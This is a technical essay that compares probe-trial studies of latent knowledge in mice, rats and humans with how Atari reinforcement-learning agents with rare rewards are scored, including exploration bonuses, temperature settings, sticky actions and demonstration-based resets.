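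Aligning the learning curves to each rat's first meal would be misleading here. The late-fed rats had already spent ten days in the maze before that meal, so they seem to master it almost at once, while the rats fed from day 1 take many days. Discovering the food late makes the rats' later learning look faster, whereas a loss of flexibility in a neural network would make its later learning look slower.

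### Taking the reward away for a few trials

Blodgett, Tolman and Honzik revealed hidden knowledge by adding a reward. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) instead removed the reward on *probe trials*, which were test trials placed among the training trials.

Their main task used two tones, a target that signaled water and a foil that brought a time-out if the mouse licked. The mouse, with its head held still, heard a tone for a tenth of a second and then had 1.75 seconds to lick. A time-out made it wait 7 to 9 seconds for the next trial instead of 2 or 3. Each day the mouse did about 400 of these rewarded trials in two blocks. Between the blocks, a motor moved the water tube out of the mouse's sight and out of reach of its whiskers, and the tones continued for 20 to 40 trials. An infrared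 beam detected licks at the empty space.

The researchers measured discrimination with the *sensitivity index*

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of target tones that the mouse licks to (the hit rate) and F is the share of foils that it licks to (the false-alarm rate). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A mouse that licks equally often to both tones has a d′ of 0, however much it licks.

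Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the 14 mice had these average results:

| Block | Licked to target | Licked to foil | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, before the probe | 91.3% | 81.9% | 0.40 |
| Probe | 89.1% | 15.5% | 2.46 |
| Rewarded, after the probe | 89.7% | 77.7% | 0.53 |

(The last column averages the d′ of individual mice, so it differs slightly from what the average percentages would give.)

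With the tube in place, the mice licked in response to nearly every stimulus. Without it, they still licked to the target but mostly ignored the foil. When the tube came back, they licked to the foil again. They could not have learned the difference during a few dozen unrewarded trials and forgotten it minutes later.

Early in training, mice barely discriminated between the tones even with the tube removed. In probes during the first 500 trials, they licked to only 36% of targets and 25% of foils, for a d′ of about 0.3. In later probes, licking to both tones increased a little, as if the mice had learned that tones meant water, and soon afterwards the mice began to tell the tones apart. This sequence was not visible in the rewarded trials.

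Kuchibhotla and colleagues call the growth of this knowledge *acquisition* and its appearance in rewarded trials *expression*. The seven mice they followed throughout reached expert level after an average of 1,765 training trials as measured in probes, and 4,728 as measured in rewarded trials. The slowest mouse needed four times as many trials as the fastest to reach expert level in rewarded trials (8,838 against 2,187), but less than twice as many in probes (2,332 against 1,348).

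The method may exaggerate how alike the mice were. After 60 to 150 probe trials over three to six days, mice began to lick less in probes because they had learned that a missing tube meant no water. The researchers therefore used each mouse's probe results only up to the peak of its hit rate. Six days of training at 400 trials a day is 2,400 trials, so a mouse that acquired the task much later than that would have been hard to measure.

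The researchers also fitted a model of learning to each mouse and tested which parameters could produce the differences between mice. Varying only the effect of the testing context produced 99.7% of the observed spread in learning curves, so they concluded that context matters more than "smartness". But varying only the speed of learning produced 74.8%. Because these percentages overlap, they do not rule out real differences in how fast the mice learned.

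### Other tasks and other species

A mouse might lick at a tube just because it is there. Kuchibhotla and colleagues therefore had other mice press a lever instead, and brought in the tube only to deliver water a mouse had already earned. Rewarded and probe trials then looked the same until the mouse responded. The false-alarm rate still fell from 80% in rewarded trials to 37.5% in probe trials, while the hit rate fell from 95% to 86.5%.

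Six freely moving rats learned that a tone alone meant food, but that the same tone after a light meant no food. They did not have to do anything to get the food, so the researchers measured the share of a five-second window that each rat spent at the food cup. Early in training, the rats spent 61% of the window at the cup after the food signal and 50% after the no-food signal. In probes, they spent 70% and 31%. Two ferrets that had to tell two trains of clicks apart also did much better in probes, though the researchers followed only one of them throughout training.

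In older fear-conditioning data from eight rats, better discrimination came with more activity. A tone warned of a shock unless a light came before it, and frightened rats stopped pressing a lever for sugar water. In a test without shocks, the rats still stopped pressing for the tone alone but pressed more after the light and tone.

### Knowledge and expression, discovery and mastery

Using a probe to separate knowledge from expression is different from separating discovery from mastery. The mice in the tone task drank from the tube in one or two sessions before training began, so they had discovered the water before trial 1 and the whole learning curve reflects mastery. Based on the probes, the mice took about 1,765 trials to acquire the task and nearly 3,000 more to use what they knew consistently. By contrast, the late-fed rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze acquired much of their knowledge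 before they discovered the food.

To date all these changes, an experimenter needs a log of rewards as well as probes, because a mouse that has never found the water would fail a probe, and so would one that drinks regularly but hasn't noticed that the tones differ. Probes can also miss knowledge. Moore and Kuchibhotla point out that a probe still depends on a response the animal learned with rewards, so an animal that knows what a tone means but has not learned to lick for water would seem to know nothing.

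A similar problem arises in the study of infants. Babies do not usually reach for a hidden object until they are about eight months old, and Jean Piaget concluded that younger babies do not know the object still exists. Later experimenters instead measured how long babies looked. Five-month-olds looked longer when a screen lifted and the object behind it had vanished, so they had apparently expected it to be there. Engineers can run a similar test on a program by freezing its policy and switching off random exploration.

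### A weaker urge to act

Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, found the same improvement in people but explained it differently. Their 60 participants saw twelve invented figures, one at a time, and had to learn which six to press a button for. A correct press earned 2 cents, a wrong press lost 2 cents, and not pressing brought no money or feedback. The 588 trials included five probe blocks of 36 trials each, all without feedback. The researchers told participants to respond as before in these blocks.

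In probes, d′ was 0.47 higher than in the 36 trials before. Some of that gain could come from ordinary learning, because the probe always came later. Comparing probes with the 36 trials after them reverses this bias and gives an advantage of 0.15. If people were learning at a steady pace, the average of the two, about 0.3, is a fair estimate of the effect. This estimate may not apply to people who struggle with the task, because the researchers excluded 25 of their 85 volunteers for failing to learn it well enough.

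Unlike the mice, people also pressed less for the right figures. Hits fell by 8 percentage points and false alarms by 15. Kurtenbach and colleagues therefore suspected a change in *response bias*, a general readiness to act whatever the stimulus. They measured it as

c = ½[z(H) + z(F)]

so that a higher c means more pressing. A person who presses for 84% of the right figures and 50% of the wrong ones has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0.5. Someone who presses for 50% and 16% also has a d′ of 1, but a c of −0.5. Both discriminate equally well, and one is simply more cautious. In the experiment, c fell by 0.47 in probes.

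Since d′ rose as well, bias may seem unable to explain the result. To find out, the researchers fitted a model in which each figure has a value Q that moves 6% of the way towards the outcome, +1 or −1, each time the person presses and gets feedback. The probability of pressing is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q + b)/τ))

where b is the general bias and τ, the *temperature*, sets how loosely choices follow the learned values. If probes helped people make better use of what they knew, τ should be lower in probes. If people merely became more cautious, b should be. The model with a separate b for probes fitted best. Giving probes their own τ made the fit worse, after the usual penalty for an extra parameter, than making no distinction at all.

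A change in b can raise d′ because P follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose a person presses for 95% of the right figures and 80% of the wrong ones, both on the upper part of the curve. Lowering b/τ by 2 reduces these to 72% and 35%. The false-alarm rate drops about twice as far as the hit rate, and d′ rises from 0.80 to 0.96, although no figure's value has changed. People did start high on the curve. For 50 of the 60, the best-fitting starting value was positive, so they tended to press for figures they knew nothing about. Kurtenbach and colleagues sensibly suggest that they did this because pressing was the only way to learn what a figure was worth. That reason doesn't apply in a probe, where people learn nothing by pressing.

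### Whether bias can explain the mice

The mice changed far more than this mechanism allows. At their average rates, a shift in b large enough to cut licking to the foil from 82% to 15.5% would also have cut licking to the target from 91% to about 30%, but the mice still licked to 89% of targets. No shift in b could raise d′ above about 0.53 from those starting rates, and the mice reached 2.46.

Kuchibhotla and colleagues had in fact tested a shift of this sort on their own data. It fitted better than a change in temperature, but it could not reproduce the rewarded and probe curves together. Their best model gives each tone a learned excitation E, which favours licking, and a learned inhibition I, which opposes it:

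P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(E − kI)/σ))

Here σ acts as the temperature. The factor k is 1 in probes and lower when reward is available. Training builds strong inhibition for the foil and little for the target, so lowering k increases licking to the foil but barely affects licking to the target. Kurtenbach and colleagues did not include such a model among their four. Fitting the same set of models to the human and animal data would be an obvious next step.

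Another form of bias comes closer to the mouse results. Suppose that a mouse licks to every sound on 79% of rewarded trials and behaves as it does in probes on the rest. It would then lick to 82% of foils, as the mice did, and to 98% of targets, compared with the 91% observed. This bias is a general urge to act, but it also hides what the mouse knows. The two groups therefore disagree less than it seems. Both hold that removing the reward leaves the learned values unchanged and affects only how the learner acts on them. They disagree about whether discrimination in rewarded trials accurately reflects those values. In mice it clearly does not, but the smaller change in people could come from caution alone.

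Licking to both tones may even have been a good strategy for the mice. Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated that it earns the most water early in training, when missing a drink is worse than losing a few seconds to a wrong lick.

Different tasks could better distinguish between the explanations. Kurtenbach and colleagues predict that probes won't improve performance when people see the outcomes of both options whatever they choose, because people then have no special reason to press. In a task that favours holding back, they expect probes to worsen performance. If rewards generally mask knowledge, probes should improve discrimination in both tasks.

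Tasks with two active responses are also useful, because a general urge to act does not favour either one. Neuroscience News' *Mice Strategize* describes an experiment in which mice responded to sounds by turning a wheel. Most of their errors came from a preference for one choice, and short unrewarded blocks changed their strategy abruptly. The researchers interpreted the preference as a form of exploration, which supports the idea that errors can be strategic. But dropping a one-sided preference would raise the share of correct answers even if d′ stayed the same, so d′ is needed to distinguish between the two explanations.

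### Early signs of knowledge in the brain

If a mouse licks to the foil without expecting water, its brain activity might show this even when no probe is run. In *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in the auditory cortex. They recorded neurons over several weeks in five mice learning the two-tone task and in three that heard tones unrelated to reward. They then used a statistical method to group the neurons by when in a trial they were active, on which trials, and at what stage of training.

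One group of 155 neurons became active late in a trial, after the mouse had licked in response to the target sound. This activity was absent when the mouse heard the target but did not lick, so it was not a delayed response to the sound. It was just as strong in probes, where there was no water and the mice licked less, so it did not come from drinking or the amount of licking. Drieu and colleagues concluded that the activity reflected the expectation of reward. It appeared within about 40 rewarded licks, grew stronger as the mice improved, and faded once they were expert.

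The same activity occurred after some licks to the foil. In one mouse, it followed 101 of 423 false alarms in rewarded trials. Across the five mice, false alarms followed by this activity were most common during acquisition and rare afterwards. The mice therefore seem to have made most later errors without expecting water, as the masking account would predict. However, this evidence is not fully independent of the probes, because the researchers used probe performance to decide when acquisition ended.

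To test whether the auditory cortex contributes to learning, researchers silenced it in eight genetically modified mice by shining light on it during 90% of rewarded trials. Eight control mice received the same light, but it did not silence their cortex. The auditory cortex worked normally in all the mice during the probes, so poor results there would point to poor learning rather than trouble hearing or responding at the time. The silenced mice discriminated less well in the probes than the controls. Silencing the visual cortex did not impair performance, nor did silencing the auditory cortex for the first time in four mice that were already expert.

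In other groups, the silencing light came on only after the mouse had licked, when it could no longer affect that response but could still affect what the mouse learned from it. Silencing after licks to the foil lowered accuracy in probes over the first six days. Silencing after licks to the target delayed discrimination by another measure but had no clear effect on probe accuracy. The evidence that this activity helps mice learn is therefore stronger for mistakes than for successes. Because silencing stops every signal in the area at that moment, these experiments cannot show that the 155 neurons were responsible.

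A separate group of 704 neurons was active when a mouse correctly held back from licking to the foil. If the mouse did lick, the group's activity dropped abruptly at the first lick. This activity was present early in training and stayed about as strong throughout, while the mice held back more and more often. When the researchers silenced the auditory cortex for the whole trial, the mice licked to the foil more. Learning what the foil means and holding back from licking to it therefore appear to depend on partly different neurons, which would help explain why mice can learn the meaning thousands of trials before they manage to hold back.

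## Choosing scoring rules for Atari games with rare rewards

Any published Atari score depends on choices about whether to freeze the program's policy during testing (as in a probe trial), how long to train, how much randomness to allow and how to average over games. When rewards are rare, these choices affect whether the score mainly reflects how soon the program found the reward or how well it played afterwards.

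### Four ways to score a training run

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, reviewed how researchers used the standard software for running Atari games in experiments. They compared four scoring rules:

| Rule | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Evaluation after learning | Average test score of the frozen final policy |
| Best policy | Average test score of the best policy saved during training |
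| Area under the learning curve | Average score over the whole of training |
| Performance during training | Average score over the most recent training episodes |

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends scoring agents on their performance during training, averaged over the last 100 episodes before each of 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, because an agent should keep improving as it learns. An agent tested only at the end could spend all of its training exploring, then switch to its best behaviour for the test.

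That objection is fair if the aim is to measure how well an agent performs while it learns, but a researcher measuring mastery needs a test without exploration. Mhammedi and Cohan's method searches for rewards before it trains any policy, so the recommended rule would show no progress during the search, even if the search was succeeding. Testing a frozen policy at regular intervals measures the agent's skill at each point, and a log of first rewards records when the agent found them.

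The area under the curve combines the delays from discovery and mastery, and it can also hide a collapse. On Centipede, Machado and colleagues trained an algorithm that scored high early and then lost its skill. It still looked much better by area than DQN, which scored lower but was more stable.

Reporting the best policy hides collapses in performance and rewards luck. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of episodes and never improves. A researcher tests it for ten episodes after every million frames, 200 times in all. There is a 96% chance that at least one test will contain two or more successes, so the "best" policy will appear to succeed at least 20% of the time. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes removes this bias.

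The choice between final and best scores matters for ordinary agents too. Machado and colleagues scored DQN at four points in training, and the last score was the highest in only 35 of 60 games.

### Randomness in the agent and in the game

Exploration noise left on during testing can hide how well an agent has learned a skill. Suppose an agent has learned a route that takes 100 decisions, and any random action along the way is fatal. If it acts at random 1% of the time, it completes the route in 37% of attempts. If it acts at random 5% of the time, it completes the route in fewer than 1% of attempts, and a researcher might conclude that it had barely learned the route.

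Switching the noise off does not always help. Machado and colleagues note that epsilon-greedy policies tend to score higher on Atari games than policies that always choose the top-rated action. One possible reason is that a random action can free an agent stuck repeating itself. Testing the same policy with and without noise would show how much the noise affects its score.

Almost all Atari games are deterministic, so the same button presses from the start always produce the same result. A program that finds a reward once can earn it again by repeating its presses exactly, without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an algorithm that stores the sequences it has tried and replays the best one. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN.

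They then introduced *sticky actions*, which make the game ignore the agent's new action with 25% probability at each frame and repeat the previous one. The average delay is only a third of a frame, and the agent's chosen action is ignored for all four frames of a decision just 0.4% of the time. But the Brute's score on Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

In a game with a rare reward, sticky actions make the score a better measure of mastery because the agent has to reach the reward under slightly different conditions each time. Some researchers instead begin each test with a random number of idle steps, but the rest of the game stays deterministic, and in Freeway the idle steps have no effect.

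### How the training budget changes which games are hard

Freeway is a simple game in which the player guides a chicken across a road and scores a point for each crossing. Cars knock the chicken back. The game is usually listed as a hard-exploration game because the player gets nothing for crossing only part of the road.

Machado and colleagues trained DQN on Freeway with sticky actions. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, did the same with Rainbow, a stronger learner. Each score is an average over five runs:

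| Learner | Exploration | 10 million frames | 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Epsilon-greedy | 13.8 | 31.7 |
| Rainbow | Epsilon-greedy | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| Rainbow | Random Network Distillation bonus | 32.2 | 33.3 |

With Rainbow, Freeway was no longer a hard exploration problem at 10 million frames, and the bonus added nothing. DQN's average was lower at that point, mainly because runs that had found the reward were still improving, rather than because some runs had mastered the game and others had not found the reward. At least four of DQN's five runs must already have been scoring, because the standard deviation across them was only 8.1, and even two runs at zero would have put it above 11.

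The full budget of 200 million frames is about 38 days of play. Many recent papers use a much smaller benchmark, Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 decisions (400,000 frames, or a little under two hours) on each of 26 games. Freeway is hard again at this smaller budget.

The recommended average over 100 training episodes is also impossible with this training budget, which covers only about 50 games of Freeway at a little over two minutes each. Researchers therefore have to test the policy separately, typically for 100 episodes, about twice as many as it was trained on.

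### Special settings for Freeway

*Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, an agent that learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the game will do next. IRIS trains its policy inside this simulation, so it needs less play in the real game. The researchers noted that a random policy would almost certainly never score in Freeway within the benchmark's budget. Such a policy keeps changing direction, so it makes little progress, and the cars push it back.

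IRIS chooses its actions at random in proportion to the policy's preferences. If the network gives action i the number xᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

e^(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature. Micheli and colleagues normally set τ to 1 while the agent gathered experience, but for Freeway alone they lowered it to 0.01.

Temperature has a large effect even before the network has learned anything. Suppose the agent can move up, move down or stay put, and the untrained network happens to score moving up 0.05 higher than the other two actions. At a temperature of 1, the agent moves up 34% of the time. At 0.01, it moves up 99% of the time and may well get across the road.

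If the network happens to rate moving down highest, the low temperature keeps the chicken at the bottom until an update changes that rating, so the setting does not guarantee a discovery. It replaces a random walk, which almost never works, with long runs of a single action, and one of those runs may use the right action. According to Micheli and colleagues, most earlier methods on the benchmark got the same benefit from choosing the top-rated action and gradually reducing random exploration.

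IRIS averaged 31.1 crossings in Freeway, slightly above the human score of 29.6. Once it had received a few rewards, its world model learned what led to them. The result shows that IRIS can master the game after discovering the reward, but not that it would have discovered the reward with the settings it used for the other games.

Learning inside a simulation adds another step between discovery and mastery. Micheli and colleagues call this a "double exploration problem". The agent must first find something new in the real game so that the world model can learn it, and then the policy must find it again inside the model. In Frostbite, finishing the first level takes a long and unlikely series of actions, and the world model simulated later levels poorly. When IRIS had 100 times as much experience, though fewer updates per step, its Frostbite score rose only from 259 to 290.

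### Checking whether 6.4 crossings means one successful run

*DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lowered the temperature further on Freeway, to 0.0001. Its agent also learns a world model, with an extra component that focuses on moving objects. The final policies from five runs, each tested over 100 episodes, averaged 6.4 crossings. In the same table, the world-model agent DIAMOND scored 33, while STORM, OC-STORM, DreamerV3 and HarmonyDream scored 0.

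DyMoDreamer's average score of 6.4 over five runs of Freeway probably reflects one success and four failures. Five times 6.4 is 32, the usual score of an agent that has mastered the game, and agents that start scoring in Freeway usually go on to score around 30. But Zhang and colleagues give only the average, so it could also reflect two or three half-trained runs, or an agent that was generally bad at crossing the road.

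*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) allows a firmer answer for a different agent. The paper changes how a world model is trained, pushing its predictions slightly towards outcomes that bring more reward. A policy trained in this optimistic simulation should try promising actions more often in the real game. Adding the change to STORM and DreamerV3 produced O-STORM and O-DreamerV3.

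Over five runs, O-STORM averaged 6.38 crossings on Freeway, almost the same as DyMoDreamer. Mete and colleagues also report a median and interquartile mean of 0. The interquartile mean of five runs is the average of the middle three, so the four lowest runs scored zero and the other must have scored 31.9. O-STORM failed to find the reward, or at least to learn from it, in four runs and played about as well as a human in the fifth.

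O-STORM scored on Freeway in one of five runs and STORM in none. Mete and colleagues point out this difference, but it is very weak evidence. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed and only one of the ten runs succeeded, it would be an O-STORM run half the time. O-DreamerV3 scored zero in all ten of its runs.

Optimism probably helps little before the agent finds its first reward. A world model trained only on zero rewards has little basis for predicting that one outcome will bring more reward than another. Optimism may be more useful once the agent has found some rewards and needs to look for better ones.

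The special temperature also makes DyMoDreamer's score hard to interpret. Its advantage over DreamerV3 on Freeway might come from the new component, the temperature or luck. Training DreamerV3 at a temperature of 0.0001 and running each agent more than five times would help separate these explanations.

Older Freeway averages put an upper limit on how often agents failed. Micheli and colleagues list an average of 19.3 over 100 runs for a method called SPR. If no run can average more than about 34, at least 57 of the 100 must have scored, and all 100 might have scored at a lower level. MuZero and EfficientZero, which plan ahead by searching through possible moves, each averaged 21.8 over three runs. That average could come from two experts and one failure, or from three agents that had learned to head upwards without dodging cars.

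### Averaging over 26 games

Atari games award points on very different scales, so researchers usually convert them to a *human-normalised score*:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches the human players. On Freeway, where random play scores 0 and the human score is 30, a run with 32 crossings gets 107% and a run that never crosses gets 0%.

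The mean and median over all 26 games can react very differently to a discovery in one of them. DyMoDreamer's mean human-normalised score was 156.6%. If all five runs had mastered Freeway, the mean would have risen by about 3 percentage points, but the median, recalculated from the published game scores, would have risen from 76% to 110%. (The paper gives a median of 71.3%.) The median would move so far because the agent scored below 40% on 13 games, including Freeway, and above 112% on the other 13, which leaves a wide gap in the middle of the ranking.

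Almost all of a gain in the mean score can come from two games. O-DreamerV3 had a mean of 152.68%, compared with 97.45% for DreamerV3. Krull contributed about 31 points of this 55-point gain, Up N Down contributed about 23, and the other 24 games together added less than 2.

Even the gain on Krull did not reflect a typical run. The average score doubled from 8,320 to 16,816, but the interquartile mean fell from 8,737 to 7,213. One or two very high-scoring runs must have raised the average while the middle runs did worse.

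The best sign of improved exploration is on Private Eye, another hard-exploration game:

| Private Eye | DreamerV3 | O-DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 894 | 1,676 |
| Interquartile mean | 147 | 1,298 |
| Median | 100 | 100 |

Optimism almost doubled the mean score on Private Eye and raised the interquartile mean nearly ninefold, but the median stayed at 100 points. More runs apparently got past that level with optimism. The figures imply that at least four of O-DreamerV3's ten runs scored more than 1,000 points, while probably only one or two of DreamerV3's did. Because the human score on Private Eye is 69,571, this improvement added only 0.04 percentage points to the 26-game mean.

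Mete and colleagues also trained both agents for much longer on two games. After 40 million samples, O-DreamerV3 had nearly twice DreamerV3's average on Private Eye. On Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 with fewer samples, which a table of final scores would not show.

Hard-exploration games therefore need their own rows in the results table, with counts of successful runs. Mete and colleagues give the mean, median and interquartile mean for every game. This is already clearly better than giving the mean alone, and it was enough to reveal that only one run on Freeway succeeded.

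### How count-based bonuses work

Sampling temperature changes how an agent explores without changing what it wants. An exploration bonus changes the reward itself. The agent trains on

r = r_game + β r_bonus

where β sets the weight of the bonus. The published score should count only r_game.

To reward unfamiliar situations in a small grid world, the program can count its visits to each one. In an Atari game, almost every screen differs slightly from earlier ones, so exact counts would stay near zero. *Pseudo-counts* solve this with a model that estimates how common each screen is. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a screen now, and ρ′ the probability it would give after seeing that screen once more. The pseudo-count is

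N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

and the bonus is 1/√N̂. If a screen really made up 9 of 999 observations, one more sighting would make it 10 of 1,000. The formula then gives N̂ = 9, the correct count, and a bonus of 1/3. A familiar screen barely changes the model, so it has a high pseudo-count and earns a small bonus. Because the model treats similar screens alike, a new screen that resembles many old ones also counts as familiar.

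Taïga and colleagues tested pseudo-counts with two such models, CTS and PixelCNN. They also tested Random Network Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another that is fixed and random. The trained network makes larger errors on unfamiliar screens, and the error is the bonus. Another method, NoisyNets, uses no bonus and instead adds adjustable noise to the weights of the agent's network.

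For CTS, the best bonus weight β on Montezuma's Revenge was 0.0005. A screen with a pseudo-count of 1 then earns a bonus of 0.0005, so the agent needs 2,000 such screens to match one ordinary reward of 1. Such a small bonus can guide an agent that has no other reward, and it matters less once the agent finds real rewards.

### Giving credit to the bonus or to the learner

A researcher has to compare the same learner with and without an exploration bonus to attribute an improvement to the bonus, and compare two learners that explore in the same way to attribute it to the learner. A paper that introduces a new bonus together with a stronger learner and longer training makes neither comparison.

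The 2019 comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues kept the learner fixed, and the fuller 2021 version extended it to 60 games. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average scores over five runs were:

| Exploration method | 10 million frames | 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.5 | 553 |
| NoisyNets | 13 | 2,493 |
| Pseudo-counts (CTS) | 232 | 2,550 |
| Pseudo-counts (PixelCNN) | 18 | 2,529 |
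| Random Network Distillation | 1.5 | 2,790 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0 | 1,161 |

All the methods used Rainbow, so most of the difference from epsilon-greedy here comes from the bonuses. The methods' ranking depends on the number of training frames. At 10 million frames, CTS scored more than ten times as high as any other method. By 50 million, NoisyNets, which uses no bonus, had almost caught up. By 200 million, both kinds of pseudo-count and Random Network Distillation were clearly ahead of NoisyNets.

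On the other hard-exploration games, the high scores are mostly due to the learning algorithm. Epsilon-greedy Rainbow went from 25 points on Venture at 10 million frames to 1,460 at 50 million, slightly more than any of the bonuses achieved. On Gravitar it scored 1,148 points at 50 million frames, compared with 991 for the best bonus. These games were considered hard to explore because DQN did badly on them with epsilon-greedy exploration.

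Private Eye at 50 million frames looks like an exception. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module averaged 12,156 points there, and no other method reached 1,000, but one or two lucky runs could produce such an average.

Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others. Only NoisyNets gave a significant overall improvement over epsilon-greedy. Methods that did well on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on the full set of games.

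One possible explanation was that the researchers had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which might favour too much exploration in other games. They therefore retuned CTS and Random Network Distillation on five easier games. Both still did much better than epsilon-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge, but neither improved on easy games outside the tuning set. The best β for Random Network Distillation did not change.

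Too little training was another possible explanation. Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, but this barely helped on the hard games. Only Random Network Distillation on Montezuma's Revenge clearly improved. They kept the settings chosen for 200 million frames, so retuning for the longer run might have helped.

Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may not need some of the help an exploration bonus gives. Rainbow stores its experience and replays surprising events more often than ordinary ones, so it can learn more from a few visits to a rare reward. A weaker learner may need a bonus to bring it back to the reward many times before it learns from it.

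The early scores on Montezuma's Revenge fit this account. Epsilon-greedy Rainbow averaged 0.5 at 10 million frames, so at least one run had found the reward long before the average reached 553. If the points came from the first key, which is worth 100, the agents were reaching it in about one episode in 200. Machado and colleagues saw DQN stop at this stage, occasionally earning points but never learning to earn them consistently.

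## Starting the learner near the reward with demonstrations and resets

An exploration bonus changes how an agent searches for a reward. An experimenter can also skip most of the search by starting the agent close to the reward. Starting an episode from a chosen state instead of the normal beginning is called a *reset*, and the chosen states often come from a *demonstration*, a recorded example of successful behaviour. If an agent fails from the normal start but learns when it begins near the reward, finding the reward was at least part of its difficulty. If it also fails when it begins near the reward, it has some other problem, though the reward may be hard to find too.

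### Working backwards through a demonstration

Salimans and Chen recorded one game of Montezuma's Revenge, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. The demonstration lasts about 15 minutes and scores 71,500 points. Their algorithm trains an agent on it from the end to the beginning:

1. Save the state of the game and the score at every step of the demonstration.
2. Place a reset point near the end.
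3. Start many copies of the game (1,024 in this experiment), each at a random step in a short stretch just before the reset point.
4. Let the agent play. An episode succeeds if the agent scores at least as many points as the demonstrator did from the same step onwards.
5. Update the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm, here PPO.
6. If at least 20% of episodes succeed, move the reset point back a little.
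7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the reset point reaches the start of the game.

The agent earns reward only for scoring points, not for copying the demonstrator. The agent's network stores information from recent frames, so each episode begins with a short replay of the demonstration to fill that memory. The learning algorithm excludes the replayed steps.

The first key shows why this helps. The chance of reaching it is a product:

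P(key) = P(ladder 1) × P(rope) × P(ladder 2) × P(skull) × P(ladder 3)

Suppose a random player has a one-in-ten chance of completing each of the five parts. It then gets the key in one attempt out of 100,000 from the normal start, but in one out of ten from the foot of the last ladder. Once the agent can climb that ladder reliably, the experimenter can start it just before the skull, where its chance of getting the key is about one in ten, rather than the random player's one in 100. Each time the experimenter moves the reset point back, the agent has only one new part to learn. A random player in the real game needs about half a million steps per key because it has to get all five parts right in one attempt.

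### From 2ᴺ to N² steps

Salimans and Chen measured the saving in a small task called the *blind cliff walk*. The agent has to take N correct steps along a cliff to reach the only reward, which is at the far end. At each position, one of two actions moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge, which ends the attempt. Nothing it learns at one position helps it at another.

From the normal start, a random agent gets all N actions right with probability 2⁻ᴺ, so it needs 2ᴺ attempts on average. Most attempts end after a step or two, and the expected total is 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 steps.

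Now suppose that the agent starts k steps from the end and already knows the last k − 1 actions. It has only one action to guess, and on average it guesses wrong once before it guesses right. The wrong guess costs one step and the successful attempt takes k, so this stage takes k + 1 steps on average. Adding up the stages from k = 1 to k = N gives

2 + 3 + … + (N + 1) = N(N + 3)/2

which grows in proportion to N². With N equal to 20, the agent needs about 2.1 million steps from the normal start and 230 with resets.

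The calculation assumes that a single success teaches an action perfectly. Salimans and Chen's learner was less efficient, but over 20 runs its training time still grew exponentially from the normal start and quadratically with resets. With resets, the learner still had to make discoveries, but through N small searches instead of one very large one.

### One run on Montezuma's Revenge

After about 50 billion frames, 250 times the common Atari budget, the agent scored 74,500 points. It beat the demonstration by collecting extra diamonds, and it took advantage of a key that, unknown to the researchers, reappears after a while.

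This agent had learned a long route but could not cope with much disturbance. With sticky actions, its average score fell to about 10,000. When it acted at random 1% of the time, it averaged 8,400. Up to 30 idle steps at the start did little harm.

The result also comes from a single run. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how consistently the algorithm works. They had to tune it carefully, because an agent that acted too randomly made too many mistakes to match the demonstrator's score, while one that acted too predictably stopped learning.

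On Gravitar and Pitfall, they found no settings that worked all the way back to the start of the game. Both games are harder to make out on the shrunken screen the agent sees, and larger networks helped somewhat. Discovering the reward cannot have been the only obstacle, because the agent could start near rewards in these games too.

An ordinary learning curve is misleading during this kind of training. The start moves back whenever the success rate reaches 20%, so the rate can hover around that level while the agent masters more and more of the game. In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) describe success curves that rise and then drop suddenly each time the start moves. Plotting the position of the reset point, or regularly testing the agent from the normal start, shows its progress better.

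### Searching first and training afterwards

A human demonstration doesn't show how much work it takes to discover the rewards, because a person has already found them. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) had a program find its own demonstrations, which makes that work measurable.

The first phase of Go-Explore is a search that uses no neural network. It keeps an archive of places in the game and the best route to each. Two screens count as the same place if they look identical when shrunk to 11 × 8 pixels in a few shades of grey. The program picks a place from the archive, restores the saved game there, takes 100 random actions and adds any new places it reaches. It repeats the previous action 95% of the time, so it tends to keep moving in one direction.

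The search is almost entirely discovery. The game is deterministic during this phase, so each route is a list of button presses. The second phase, *robustification*, is mostly mastery. It uses Salimans and Chen's algorithm to train a network on the best routes, with sticky actions and random idle steps added.

On Montezuma's Revenge, 57 of 100 searches completed the first level within 1.2 billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues report a mean solution time of 640 million frames, which leaves out the 43 searches that did not finish the level. Counting each of those as 1.2 billion frames gives a restricted mean of 881 million. Dividing the total search time by the number of solutions, as in the exponential model, gives an average of about 1.5 billion frames per solution.

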